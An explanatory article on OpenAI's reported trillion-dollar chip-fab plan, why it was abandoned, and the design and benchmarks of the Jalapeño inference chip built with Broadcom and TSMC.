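# OpenAI's abandoned chip-foundry plan and its turn to a Broadcom–TSMC chip

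## What did Sam Altman propose to build, and what was the $7 trillion for?

In late 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to persuade investors, chipmakers and governments to build a worldwide network of factories for AI chips. Press reports put the cost at $5 trillion to $7 trillion; the upper figure is about a quarter of annual US economic output. In October 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had dropped the factories "for now" and was instead designing its own chip with the American company Broadcom, to be made by TSMC of Taiwan (*Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition*, 2024). OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled that chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026.

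### Fabs, foundries and the shortage of 2023

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips. In early 2024, a leading-edge fab cost $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*. Few companies can afford one, so many chip companies are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. ("Foundry" can also mean the factory itself, and the press used both "foundries" and "fabs" for the factories Altman proposed.) Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, is fabless. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, makes Nvidia's chips. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, and Intel was then trying to win more foundry business. Liedtke (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom* that Gelsinger,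 Intel's chief executive, predicted in February 2024 that Intel would be the second-largest foundry by 2030.

OpenAI wanted these factories to make accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). An AI company needs accelerators for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Inference takes more chips as people ask more questions.

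ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased demand for both jobs, at OpenAI and at its competitors. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to January 2024 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, yet Altman still complained that OpenAI could not get enough chips. OpenAI depended on Nvidia, which in turn depended on TSMC to make its chips. A company that designs its own accelerator may avoid Nvidia's prices, but it still has to wait for capacity at TSMC. Increasing the world's supply of chips requires more manufacturing capacity. According to reporters, Altman's project began as a company to design chips and became a plan to build fabs.

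### From Tigris to a network of fabs

Altman went to the Middle East in October 2023 to raise money. The New York Times, as summarised by Silicon UK, described a plan for custom chips to train AI models and compete with Nvidia's. *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), a Bloomberg report published in Fortune, gave the project's code name as Tigris. Altman was pitching a new company that would make TPU-style chips and sell them for less than Nvidia's, reducing what OpenAI paid to run ChatGPT. He had spoken to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala. He wanted tens of billions of dollars, though that sum also covered a consumer device he was developing with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. The chip company did not yet exist, and the report did not mention fabs.

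DCD, a data-centre trade publication, likewise attributed Tigris to OpenAI's growing need for chips and its wish to rely less on Nvidia. OpenAI had reportedly also considered buying a company for the same purpose.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Bloomberg reported that his side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship. He returned within days and resumed the fundraising.

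In December, Tan, Ludlow and Ghaffary (2023), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI to be second-most valuable U.S. startup*, reported the first specific sum for the chip venture: OpenAI had discussed raising $8 billion to $10 billion from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 is under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The figure came from a single unnamed person, and the reporters could not establish whether the chip money was related to the funding round that OpenAI was then discussing for itself. It is a little odd that the report described OpenAI as raising the money, because a month earlier Altman had been raising it for a separate firm.

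On 20 January 2024, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, reported from several unnamed people that Altman meant to spend the money on a global network of fabs involving the top chip manufacturers. They named Intel, TSMC and Samsung as potential partners. The plan may have changed since November, or reporters may only have learnt its full extent in January. Bloomberg treated it as the same venture and wrote that the focus on manufacturing "wasn't previously known", which fits either explanation. The G42 money was far too little for a network, since $10 billion would have bought half of one fab at the low end of the price range.

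According to people who knew his thinking, Altman believed the industry had to act immediately to have enough chips near the end of the decade. Fabs take years to build, so the plan could not have relieved the 2023 shortage. It was a bet that demand would keep outgrowing the industry's planned expansion.

On 8 February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to boost chip manufacturing for AI. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking 'trillions' to boost chip manufacturing for AI* (2024), the Journal reported that he had met investors from the UAE and the head of SoftBank, had talked to TSMC and to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and had the blessing of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In a statement to the Journal, OpenAI confirmed "productive discussions" about infrastructure and supply chains for chips, energy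 and data centres, but gave neither a sum nor a structure.

### Who would pay, who would run the fabs, who would buy

The Journal and the New York Times describe much the same arrangement. According to the Journal, as quoted in HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others*, OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies would jointly fund new foundries. Existing chipmakers would run them, and OpenAI would agree to be "a significant customer". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*, also citing the Journal, adds that Altman hoped to hire TSMC to build and operate the foundries with Middle Eastern money, preferably in the United States. Part of the money might have been borrowed.

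*Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), a Times report from September 2024 available in full from the Oman Observer, describes the original plan, citing nine unnamed people close to the discussions. The UAE would pay for several fabs, which can cost up to $43 billion each, and this would lower manufacturing costs for companies like TSMC. Nvidia, as TSMC's customer, could then make more chips. OpenAI and others would install them in new data centres, some perhaps in the UAE, which has electricity to spare.

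Altman's plan went from undercutting Nvidia with Tigris to building fabs that, in the Times's account, would have helped Nvidia sell more chips. That change makes sense if he was worried about the number of chips in the world, whoever designed them.

It also makes sense that the money had to come from others. Reuters' sources put OpenAI's expected 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and its expected loss at $5 billion. That revenue would have paid for less than a tenth of one fab at the Times's upper price. OpenAI could offer a promise to buy the chips. Such a promise is valuable to whoever finances a fab, because most of the money has to be spent before the first chip is sold.

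Reuters wrote that OpenAI had considered "building everything in-house" and raising capital for a network of foundries. This conflicts with a plan in which OpenAI would buy chips from fabs run by TSMC. The phrase may describe a separate option that OpenAI considered and rejected, or it may be imprecise; Reuters did not explain. The Journal and the Times support their version better, since they give more detail and agree that established chipmakers would have run the fabs.

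No published account establishes who would have owned the fabs, how many chips OpenAI would have committed to buy and for how many years, or who would have borne the loss if the fabs had stood idle. Even in September 2024, the Times called the details of who would pay, who would receive the money and what they would build "hazy". By then TSMC's executives had dismissed the idea and officials in Washington had objected to the UAE's part in it, so the terms may never have become any firmer.

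### What the $7 trillion counted

The $7 trillion figure is thinly sourced. In the opening paragraphs of its report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*, the Journal cites several people for a cost of "several trillion dollars" but only one for the range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. That person said the project "could require raising" that much, and much of the coverage took this to mean that Altman was asking investors for $7 trillion to make chips.

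On that reading the proposal was absurd. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Chipmakers worldwide bought about $100 billion of manufacturing equipment that year, so at that rate the sum would have covered seventy years of purchases.

The following week Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that Altman had privately described the $7 trillion as the total that all participants in such a venture would need to invest over a period of years, in everything from land and power for data centres to chip manufacturing. This contradicted the earlier reading of the figure as a single fundraising round for chips alone. The Times later published a similar account. According to two people briefed on Altman's visit to TSMC's headquarters, he said that 36 new fabs and additional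 data centres would together cost $7 trillion over "many years". Both accounts are second-hand, but they were published seven months apart and agree on what the sum included. The single source cited in the opening of the Journal's report did not specify this.

Thirty-six fabs at $43 billion each, the highest price the Times gives, would cost $1.55 trillion, or about 22 per cent of $7 trillion. This total is calculated from the newspaper's figures, and neither Altman nor OpenAI ever gave it as a budget. At the $20 billion to $30 billion per fab that Tom's Hardware quotes, the total would be between $0.7 trillion and $1.1 trillion. Each fab would have to cost about $194 billion for the fabs alone to use the full $7 trillion.

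So even with expensive fabs, nearly $5.5 trillion was for something else: data centres, the accelerators inside them, power and land. An OpenAI study that Altman took to the White House in September 2024 put the cost of one data centre with 2 million AI chips at $100 billion, according to the Times report in the Oman Observer. Such a centre would draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. At that price, the remaining trillions would have paid for about fifty of them. The fab estimate is crude, since it leaves out new machinery over those "many years", and fab prices were rising. The $7 trillion may also count some money twice, because the data centres would buy the same chips whose sale pays back the fabs. But the fabs' share would have to be more than double the estimate to reach half of the total, so most of the cost of what the press called a chip project was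 for building and powering data centres.

Altman's public remarks fit this fairly well, though he was reluctant to discuss the number. On 7 February, the day before the Journal's report, he wrote on X that the world needed more "fab capacity, energy, datacenters, etc" than people were planning to build, and that OpenAI would "try to help". Bisnow's *OpenAI Head Sam Altman Seeks $7T For Huge AI Initiative* (2024) reproduces the post, in which fabs are one of three items named. The National (2024) reported that in Dubai on 13 February, the UAE's minister for AI joked that he was looking to raise $7 trillion himself, and Altman laughed and asked the minister to tell him how.

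He was more direct at an Intel event on 21 February. According to Liedtke's report, he said the "kernel of truth" was that the world would need far more chips for AI, and that "we are not in a place where we have numbers yet". Fierce Sensors' *OpenAI CEO Altman again invokes need for oversight of AI* quotes him blaming the figure on an anonymous source: "You can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess." In March he told Lex Fridman that he had never said OpenAI was raising $7 trillion, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. That denial is narrow, since he could still have used $7 trillion in private as the total bill for everybody, as The Information had reported. His remark at Intel that there were no numbers yet is harder to reconcile with the conversation at TSMC.

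Altman also told Fridman why he expected enough demand for the chips. Most people want only one phone, he argued, so a manufacturer that makes ten times as many will not sell ten times as many. Computing power is more like energy, because the amount the world uses depends on the price. People will save expensive computing for problems like curing cancer, but if it is cheap they will also have it read their email all day. On this view, no fixed quantity of chips would be enough, and a very large investment in supply would create much of its own market. The argument depends on the price falling a long way and uses multiplying as it does, and Altman offered no estimate of either.

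The blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, reached a sum of the same order of magnitude by estimating training costs. He assumed, very roughly, that each generation of OpenAI's models costs thirty times as much to train as the last. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, so a model three generations on would cost some $2 trillion. It would also need perhaps a third of the world's computing capacity, which nobody could buy without a vast increase in chipmaking. Alexander thought the investment would probably come anyway, in pieces over decades, and he preferred that for safety reasons. Altman had earlier defended OpenAI's pace by arguing that AI progress stays gradual if developers fully use the available chips, because the supply of chips grows slowly. Alexander objected that a plan to multiply that supply all at once would remove the limit Altman's argument relied on.

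OpenAI made its firmest statement on the trillions in the Times report of September 2024. "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects," said its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois. She added that the world might spend trillions on AI infrastructure over several decades, while OpenAI was exploring a project on the scale of hundreds of billions. Altman had reportedly drawn the same distinction in private between OpenAI's project and worldwide spending. But Bloomberg Law's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) reports that by March 2026 he had been talking openly for months about plans to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

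## Why did OpenAI drop the foundry plan?

In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the factories "for now". Its unnamed sources cited the cost of a network of fabs and the time needed to build it. Others have pointed to TSMC's doubts that it could keep so many fabs busy, Washington officials' dislike of the Emirati part of the plan, and the Nvidia chief's view that the whole estimate was too high. Reuters reported none of these as OpenAI's own reason, though TSMC's reluctance and Washington's suspicion would each have made the plan slower and more expensive.

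### Money and time

Even at $20 billion each, the low end of the price range, the 36 fabs that Altman reportedly asked for would have cost $720 billion. TSMC budgeted $28 billion to $32 billion for all its capital spending in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs*, so the fabs would have used up about 24 years of that budget. They would also have cost more than all the chips sold worldwide in 2023, which totaled $526.8 billion according to the industry figures in Shilov (2024), *Global Semiconductor Sales Hit $526.8 Billion in 2023*.

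Chip-equipment suppliers would also have had to expand before they could equip the new fabs. If equipment made up two-thirds of the $720 billion, a rough assumption, the fabs would have taken everything the suppliers sell worldwide in four and a half years, at the 2023 rate reported by their trade association, SEMI (2024), leaving nothing for other customers.

TSMC, the most experienced company in the foundry business, began building its first advanced fab in Arizona in 2021. In its annual report for 2023, it expected volume production there in the first half of 2025, about four years after construction began. At the same pace, a fab begun in early 2024 would have reached volume production in 2028.

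Altman's argument for starting at once, with the end of the decade in view, is a fair reply for the industry but a weaker one for OpenAI, which would have had to find chips elsewhere while it waited. He was curter with those who mocked the price, writing, according to Daniel, that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why the effort would fail.

### Why TSMC said no

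Altman visited TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan soon after he began raising money. soAsian's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as 'podcasting bro'*, a thread on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, reproduces the New York Times account of the visit. One of the two people who told the Times about the request for 36 fabs said the executives thought it was ridiculous and nicknamed Altman a "podcasting bro". The nickname was widely repeated, but that person was its only source. A SemiWiki participant who knew the executives' ages did not believe they had used the phrase, and wondered how one would say it in Mandarin.

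On 4 June 2024, the day C.C. Wei became TSMC's chairman, a Bloomberg columnist asked him about Altman's plans, and he replied that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe", according to Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024). Wei did not elaborate, but Hung, Cherney and Blanchard, in *TSMC says it has discussed moving fabs out of Taiwan*, cite an unnamed source familiar with the talks. The source called the talks cordial and said TSMC officials had made clear that Altman wanted too many fabs. The officials feared that they could not run the fabs at the necessary 80 per cent of capacity or more. TSMC's projections at the time did not show enough demand for more than 30 new fabs.

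That last figure means only that TSMC's forecasts could not justify building more than thirty. It was not an offer to build that many. In September 2024 TSMC's spokesman told the Times that the company was open to discussions but was concentrating on its existing expansion and had "no new investment plans to disclose".

The 80 per cent is a utilisation rate, the share of a fab's capacity that is in use. It matters so much because most of a fab's cost is fixed. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, which comes to $4 billion a year whether or not the machines run. The fab can process 300,000 wafers a year (a wafer is a disc of silicon on which a fab makes many chips). Each wafer uses $3,000 of materials and power and sells for $20,000. These are invented round numbers, chosen so that the fab breaks even at just under 80 per cent.

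| Utilisation | Wafers a year | Fixed cost per wafer | Total cost per wafer | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | $13,300 | $16,300 | $1.1 billion profit |
| 80% | 240,000 | $16,700 | $19,700 | $0.08 billion profit |
| 60% | 180,000 | $22,200 | $25,200 | $0.94 billion loss |

At 60 per cent utilisation, the fab loses nearly a billion dollars a year. Thirty-six such fabs would lose about $34 billion a year, more than TSMC planned to invest in 2024.

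TSMC had recently had machines sitting idle when Altman approached it. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that utilisation of TSMC's 7-nanometre lines fell below 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 and below 60 per cent in the second, mainly because people were buying fewer phones and PCs. Even its 5-nanometre lines, which SemiAnalysis considered far ahead of anything at Samsung or Intel, had slipped to about 88 per cent.

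AI chips carry a further risk, Tom's Hardware pointed out, because designers typically make an accelerator for two or three years and then move to a newer process, while a fab takes longer than that to pay off. A foundry that built for the rush of 2024 could have capacity a few years later that was only half paid off and that its best customers no longer wanted. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, was also sceptical, saying in early 2024 that customers had been asking for three, five or ten fabs and that he could "hardly believe that one". He expected demand to be somewhere between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs.

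The plan tried to address these problems by having the UAE put up the capital and OpenAI promise to buy chips. If somebody else paid for the fab, TSMC would not have to cover the $4 billion a year in the example. But idle capacity tends to push down prices across an industry, so TSMC's existing fabs could have earned less even if it had invested nothing in the new ones. OpenAI's promise also depended on its ability to pay. To break even, the fab in the example has to sell about $4.7 billion of wafers a year, more than OpenAI's expected revenue for 2024.

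Altman would have struggled to go ahead without TSMC, because a working fab takes more than money. Engineers learn much of how to get good chips out of an advanced process by running it for years. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Tech Advances Will Keep AI Cost in Check* (2024) noted that TSMC and Samsung each invested more than $30 billion a year to stay ahead, and that a challenger would need research and expert staff as well as buildings. Even TSMC ran into delays and labour disputes in Arizona. The finest patterns on a chip also require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, at a rate of a few dozen a year. Altman seems to have recognised most of this, because his plan had established chipmakers running the fabs, but that arrangement meant the largest of them, TSMC, could stall the plan by declining to take part.

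Altman talked to Samsung and to SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, at around the same time. Neither company announced that it would join the network.

### Washington and the Gulf

In 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China to stop the Chinese military from benefiting. In 2023, it extended the rules to the UAE and other countries because officials feared that China would obtain chips through intermediaries (Fortune, *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips*, 2025). Filling an Emirati data centre with Nvidia's best chips therefore required US government approval.

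G42, the Abu Dhabi company with which OpenAI had reportedly discussed $8 billion to $10 billion, was a particular worry. On 9 January 2024, eleven days before Bloomberg reported the plan for a network of fabs, the chairman of the House committee on China, Mike Gallagher, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo about G42. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), G42 had relationships with Huawei and the genomics company BGI, both already on American blacklists. The committee named OpenAI, Microsoft and Dell among the American companies whose dealings with G42 left them open to Chinese theft of their technology. Gallagher wanted the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to supply it.

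In February 2024 Altman was telling potential investors and partners that he could not proceed without Washington's approval, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Reuters' *Sam Altman seeks US govt nod for AI chip manufacturing venture* (2024). The story mentioned national security and possible antitrust concerns. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star* suggested that regulators might object on antitrust grounds if one man controlled both the leading generative AI company and its chip supply. That was an outsider's inference, and it fits poorly with a plan in which TSMC would have run the fabs and Nvidia could have bought from them.

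The security worry was better supported. According to the Times text in soAsian's thread, some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that infrastructure in the UAE could give China a back door to important technology. A researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, told the paper that some Emirati universities had worked with Chinese ones with ties to the military. Altman replied to the officials that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would.

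The government later moved partly towards his view. In September 2024 it licensed exports of advanced chips to a facility in the UAE under a deal between Microsoft and G42, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The licence barred access for people in China and for employees of organisations headquartered there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Washington was therefore willing to bargain over finished chips, but it is unclear whether it would have let the UAE fund a large part of the world's chipmaking. There is no sign that the plan became firm enough for anyone to decide.

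### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in Dubai on 12 February 2024 that Altman's reported sum ignored progress in chip design. Computers would keep getting faster, he said, "and therefore the total amount that you need is not as much". Anyone who assumed otherwise might conclude that the world needed "14 different planets and three different galaxies and four more Suns" to power it all, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI* quotes him. He claimed that Nvidia had improved AI performance a million times over in ten years.

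Huang had a stake in the question, since the press was describing Altman's venture as a rival to Nvidia. His arithmetic is sound but incomplete. The number of chips the world needs is the amount of computing people want divided by the amount each chip can do. Huang was talking about how much each chip can do, while Altman's argument that cheap computing creates its own uses is about how much computing people want. If chips become ten times as fast and people want twenty times as much computing, the world needs twice as many chips.

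So the objection holds only if chips speed up faster than demand for computing grows, and Huang did not really argue that they would. In the same remarks he predicted that the world's stock of data centres would grow from about $1 trillion to $2 trillion within four or five years. He and Altman disagreed about how much more to build, and the million-fold improvement did little to support Huang's case for building less, because it had ended in a shortage of Nvidia's chips.

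### From fabs to data centres

By September 2024 Altman had reduced his ambition to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to nine unnamed people cited by Metz and Mickle in the Times report *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*. His new strategy was to win over American officials by helping to build data centres in the United States first. OpenAI told the Times that it was focused on American infrastructure, with the aims of keeping the country ahead and "driving re-industrialization".

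OpenAI had tried other countries before settling on the United States. In the spring its executives proposed data centres in Japan that would run on power from nuclear plants decommissioned after the Fukushima disaster, and a Japanese official laughed when they asked for 5 gigawatts. In Germany they explored a site in the North Sea with 7 gigawatts of offshore wind. In September Altman told White House officials that data centres could create up to 500,000 American jobs. OpenAI also hired two people from the Commerce Department who had worked on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

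The new sum fits data centres well. Fortune (2024) reported that the head of the power company Constellation Energy had heard that Altman wanted five to seven centres of 5 gigawatts each. OpenAI's own study put the cost of each at $100 billion, which makes $500 billion to $700 billion, excluding any fabs. The Times had written of data centres, although heise online's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others* reported that the chip factories would now come to the United States first. Data centres were also much easier to start than fabs, because OpenAI could fill them with chips that Nvidia already sold and did not need TSMC's agreement.

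The Times described talks with chipmakers, the UAE and the Commerce Department as ongoing. About a month later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the foundry plans for now and would focus on designing a chip. The Reuters sources were not authorised to discuss the matter, and OpenAI and TSMC declined to comment.

Cost and time are believable reasons, but both had been obvious since January, when Bloomberg wrote that a single fab could take tens of billions of dollars and a network would take years. Since then, Altman had asked others to fund the plan and had not got a commitment. TSMC's doubts probably mattered most, since the plan depended on an experienced operator and Wei had publicly dismissed the idea. Washington's role is harder to judge. The Times says political pressure pushed OpenAI towards American sites, but that explains where the data centres went better than why OpenAI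 dropped the fabs.

Altman went on wanting the fabs. "I would like TSMC to just build more capacity," he later told the newsletter Stratechery, according to Notebookcheck.

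## How did OpenAI, Broadcom and TSMC make a chip instead?

OpenAI instead chose to design a chip and buy some of TSMC's existing capacity. When Reuters reported the change of plan in October 2024, OpenAI had a chip team of about 20 people. Its leaders included Thomas Norrie and Richard Ho, who had both worked on Google's TPU. Reuters's unnamed sources said the team had been working with Broadcom for months on a chip for inference. Through Broadcom, OpenAI had secured capacity at TSMC to make it in 2026. Demand was higher for training chips at the time, but analysts thought demand for inference chips could overtake it.

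OpenAI expected to keep using other companies' chips alongside its own. It was adding AMD's MI300X accelerators, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, to the Nvidia GPUs it already used. It was also wary of hiring Nvidia's engineers, because it wanted to stay on good terms with the company and get its new Blackwell chips.

### Who does what

OpenAI decides the architecture: what calculating units the chip has, how much memory, and how data moves between them. Broadcom turns that into a physical layout that a fab can manufacture. It also supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip, and the Tomahawk switches that connect many chips into one system. TSMC fabricates the chip, and Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, works on the boards and racks. Google has long used Broadcom in much the same way for its TPUs.

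OpenAI (2026) confirmed Broadcom's and Celestica's roles when it unveiled the chip, but did not name TSMC in the announcement. The evidence for TSMC's role comes from Reuters' sources and later technical analyses. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* and a SemiAnalysis report of the same name (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) both say the chip is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis staff into its labs.

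### From tape-out to Hot Chips

By February 2025 the team had grown to 40 and expected to finish the design within a few months, according to *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia. The next step would be tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to the foundry. A tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first chips come back about six months later. If they do not work, the designers have to find the fault and tape out again. Industry sources put the cost of one version of an ambitious chip at $500 million, and perhaps twice that with software and surrounding hardware. The larger sum is a twentieth of the cost of a leading-edge fab at the low end of the price range.

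The same report called the chip "training-focused" but also said OpenAI would use it mainly to run models. Either the chip's purpose was still changing or someone described it incorrectly. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the finished chip isn't designed for training.

OpenAI and Broadcom announced their collaboration on 13 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) said that it would design 10 gigawatts of accelerators and systems, and that Broadcom would deploy the racks in data centres owned by OpenAI and its partners. Deployment was to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The companies had signed a term sheet for the racks, which usually sets out the main terms of a deal before the full contract.

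OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, according to Shan and colleagues. It unveiled the chip on 24 June 2026, when engineering samples were already running its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in the lab. On 25 August its engineers presented the design and the first benchmarks at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference.

### Why memory limits the speed

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory and do one multiplication and one addition with each. Fetching the weights takes longer than the arithmetic.

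Jalapeño's memory can deliver up to 15.4 terabytes a second, or 30.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each. At that precision, its arithmetic units can do 13.4 petaFLOPS, or 13.4 million billion operations a second, which is enough for about 435 operations on each weight delivered. Generating a token for one user takes only two operations per weight, so a chip serving a single user would leave more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity idle.

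Operators get around this by batching, or fetching each weight once and using it for many users. By the same calculation, it would take a little over 200 users to keep Jalapeño's units busy. But bigger batches make each user wait longer, and the chip must also fetch each user's separate KV cache, the model's stored record of the conversation so far. Memory is less of a constraint during prefill, the phase when the model reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process many tokens at once with the same weights, and arithmetic becomes the limit.

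High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the fetching by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the accelerator. Jalapeño has 216 GB of HBM4, a generation newer than the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

But bandwidth helps little if the data arrives late. On a GPU, data requests pass through a complicated memory system with long delays, which programmers hide by giving each core a lot of work at once. A small batch does not contain enough work to hide them. Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each with its own slice of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. If the split is even, each core slice has about 3.4 GB of memory beside it and can read 240 GB a second. Software places the weights and the KV cache next to the cores that will use them. Cores combine their results over a dedicated network, and a general one carries everything else.

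This makes programming harder. Someone has to decide where the data goes, and the cores depend on prefetching, or requesting data before they need it. Shan and colleagues consider prefetching less predictable than the explicit copying that other accelerators use. They think OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, to search for the arrangements that work best.

OpenAI also chose to run prefill (processing the prompt) and generation on the same chips. Operators of Nvidia and AMD systems often get better performance by giving each job its own group of GPUs. That works while the balance between the two jobs is steady, but the balance changes throughout the day, and chips then sit idle in the group with too little work.

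OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) confirms the 700-watt rating and adds that the chip never sustained more than 550 watts in the tests. The memory and arithmetic figures come from OpenAI's slides at Hot Chips, which ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported from the event. ServeTheHome gives the memory as 216 GiB, or about 232 GB in decimal units. More importantly, the 13.4 petaFLOPS figure is for a revised version of the chip, B0, according to Shan and colleagues. B0 was still in the fab in August, and OpenAI ran its benchmarks on the original version, A0.

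### Racks, pods and a trillion-parameter model

Each tray holds eight Jalapeños and each rack holds 16 trays, for 128 chips per rack. A second rack beside it holds the ordinary processors that feed them. Each chip can exchange data with the others in its rack at 600 GB a second, and with chips in 15 other racks at 200 GB a second. The 16 racks form a pod of 2,048 chips.

Even the faster link has only about a 26th of the bandwidth of the chip's own memory. Chips that split a single layer have to swap results constantly, so they belong in the same rack. The slower links suit mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them.

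A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, fills 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. Holding it takes at least three Jalapeños, which leaves almost 150 GB for KV caches. Three chips could read the whole model about 92 times a second. If every token needs every weight, one user can get at most about 92 tokens a second, even with no other users.

More chips raise that ceiling because each reads a smaller share of the model. A rack of 128 chips has a combined bandwidth of 1,971 terabytes a second, so it could read the model about 3,900 times a second. Tom's Hardware says more than 2,000 times, but it starts from OpenAI's less precise figure of "more than 1 PB/s" for the rack.

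Real systems run far below this. At 3,900 tokens a second, each token takes about a quarter of a millisecond. A model's layers have to run in order, so a 60-layer model leaves about 4 microseconds per layer to fetch weights, do the arithmetic and swap results between chips. One extra microsecond of delay per layer would cut the speed by about a fifth. Reading the KV cache also uses bandwidth. OpenAI's best published speed for one user on a trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2.5, is 694 tokens a second. The test may have used less than a full rack, but Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model that reads only some of its weights for each token, which should make it faster.

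Shan and colleagues report that the two racks together draw roughly 160 kilowatts. At that rate, the 10 gigawatts in the October 2025 agreement would power about 8 million Jalapeños, if cooling used no power and every later generation drew the same power.

### How it compares with Nvidia's chips

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. The requests had prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. OpenAI divided the throughput by each chip's rated power because its data centres are short of electricity. In the table, Jalapeño's figure comes first.

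| Model | Nvidia chip | Peak tokens per second per kW | Time to complete a request | Top speed for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 v. 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 s v. 1.80 s | 1,459 v. 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 19,641 v. 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 s v. 5.99 s | 700 v. 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 18,195 v. 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 s v. 5.31 s | 694 v. 182 |

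The throughput column seems to count prompt and answer tokens together. If so, about eight in nine are prompt tokens, and the column reflects prefill speed more than generation speed.

OpenAI also published gains of 54, 104 and 56 times, which compare throughput at the fastest speed the Nvidia system can give a user. On GPT-OSS, the GB200 was handling a single request at that speed, according to Shan and colleagues, whereas Jalapeño could run faster, so it could serve many users at once. The ratio is real, but it applies to a very expensive way to run an Nvidia chip.

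Nvidia's GB300 overtakes Jalapeño when throughput is measured per chip. It is rated at 1,400 watts, twice Jalapeño's rating, and TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts its throughput per package 20 to 25 per cent higher. From OpenAI's numbers, the lead works out at 20 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 30 per cent for Kimi. But a GB300 joins two large pieces of silicon, while Jalapeño has only one for its arithmetic, so this lead does not mean that Nvidia gets more out of TSMC's capacity.

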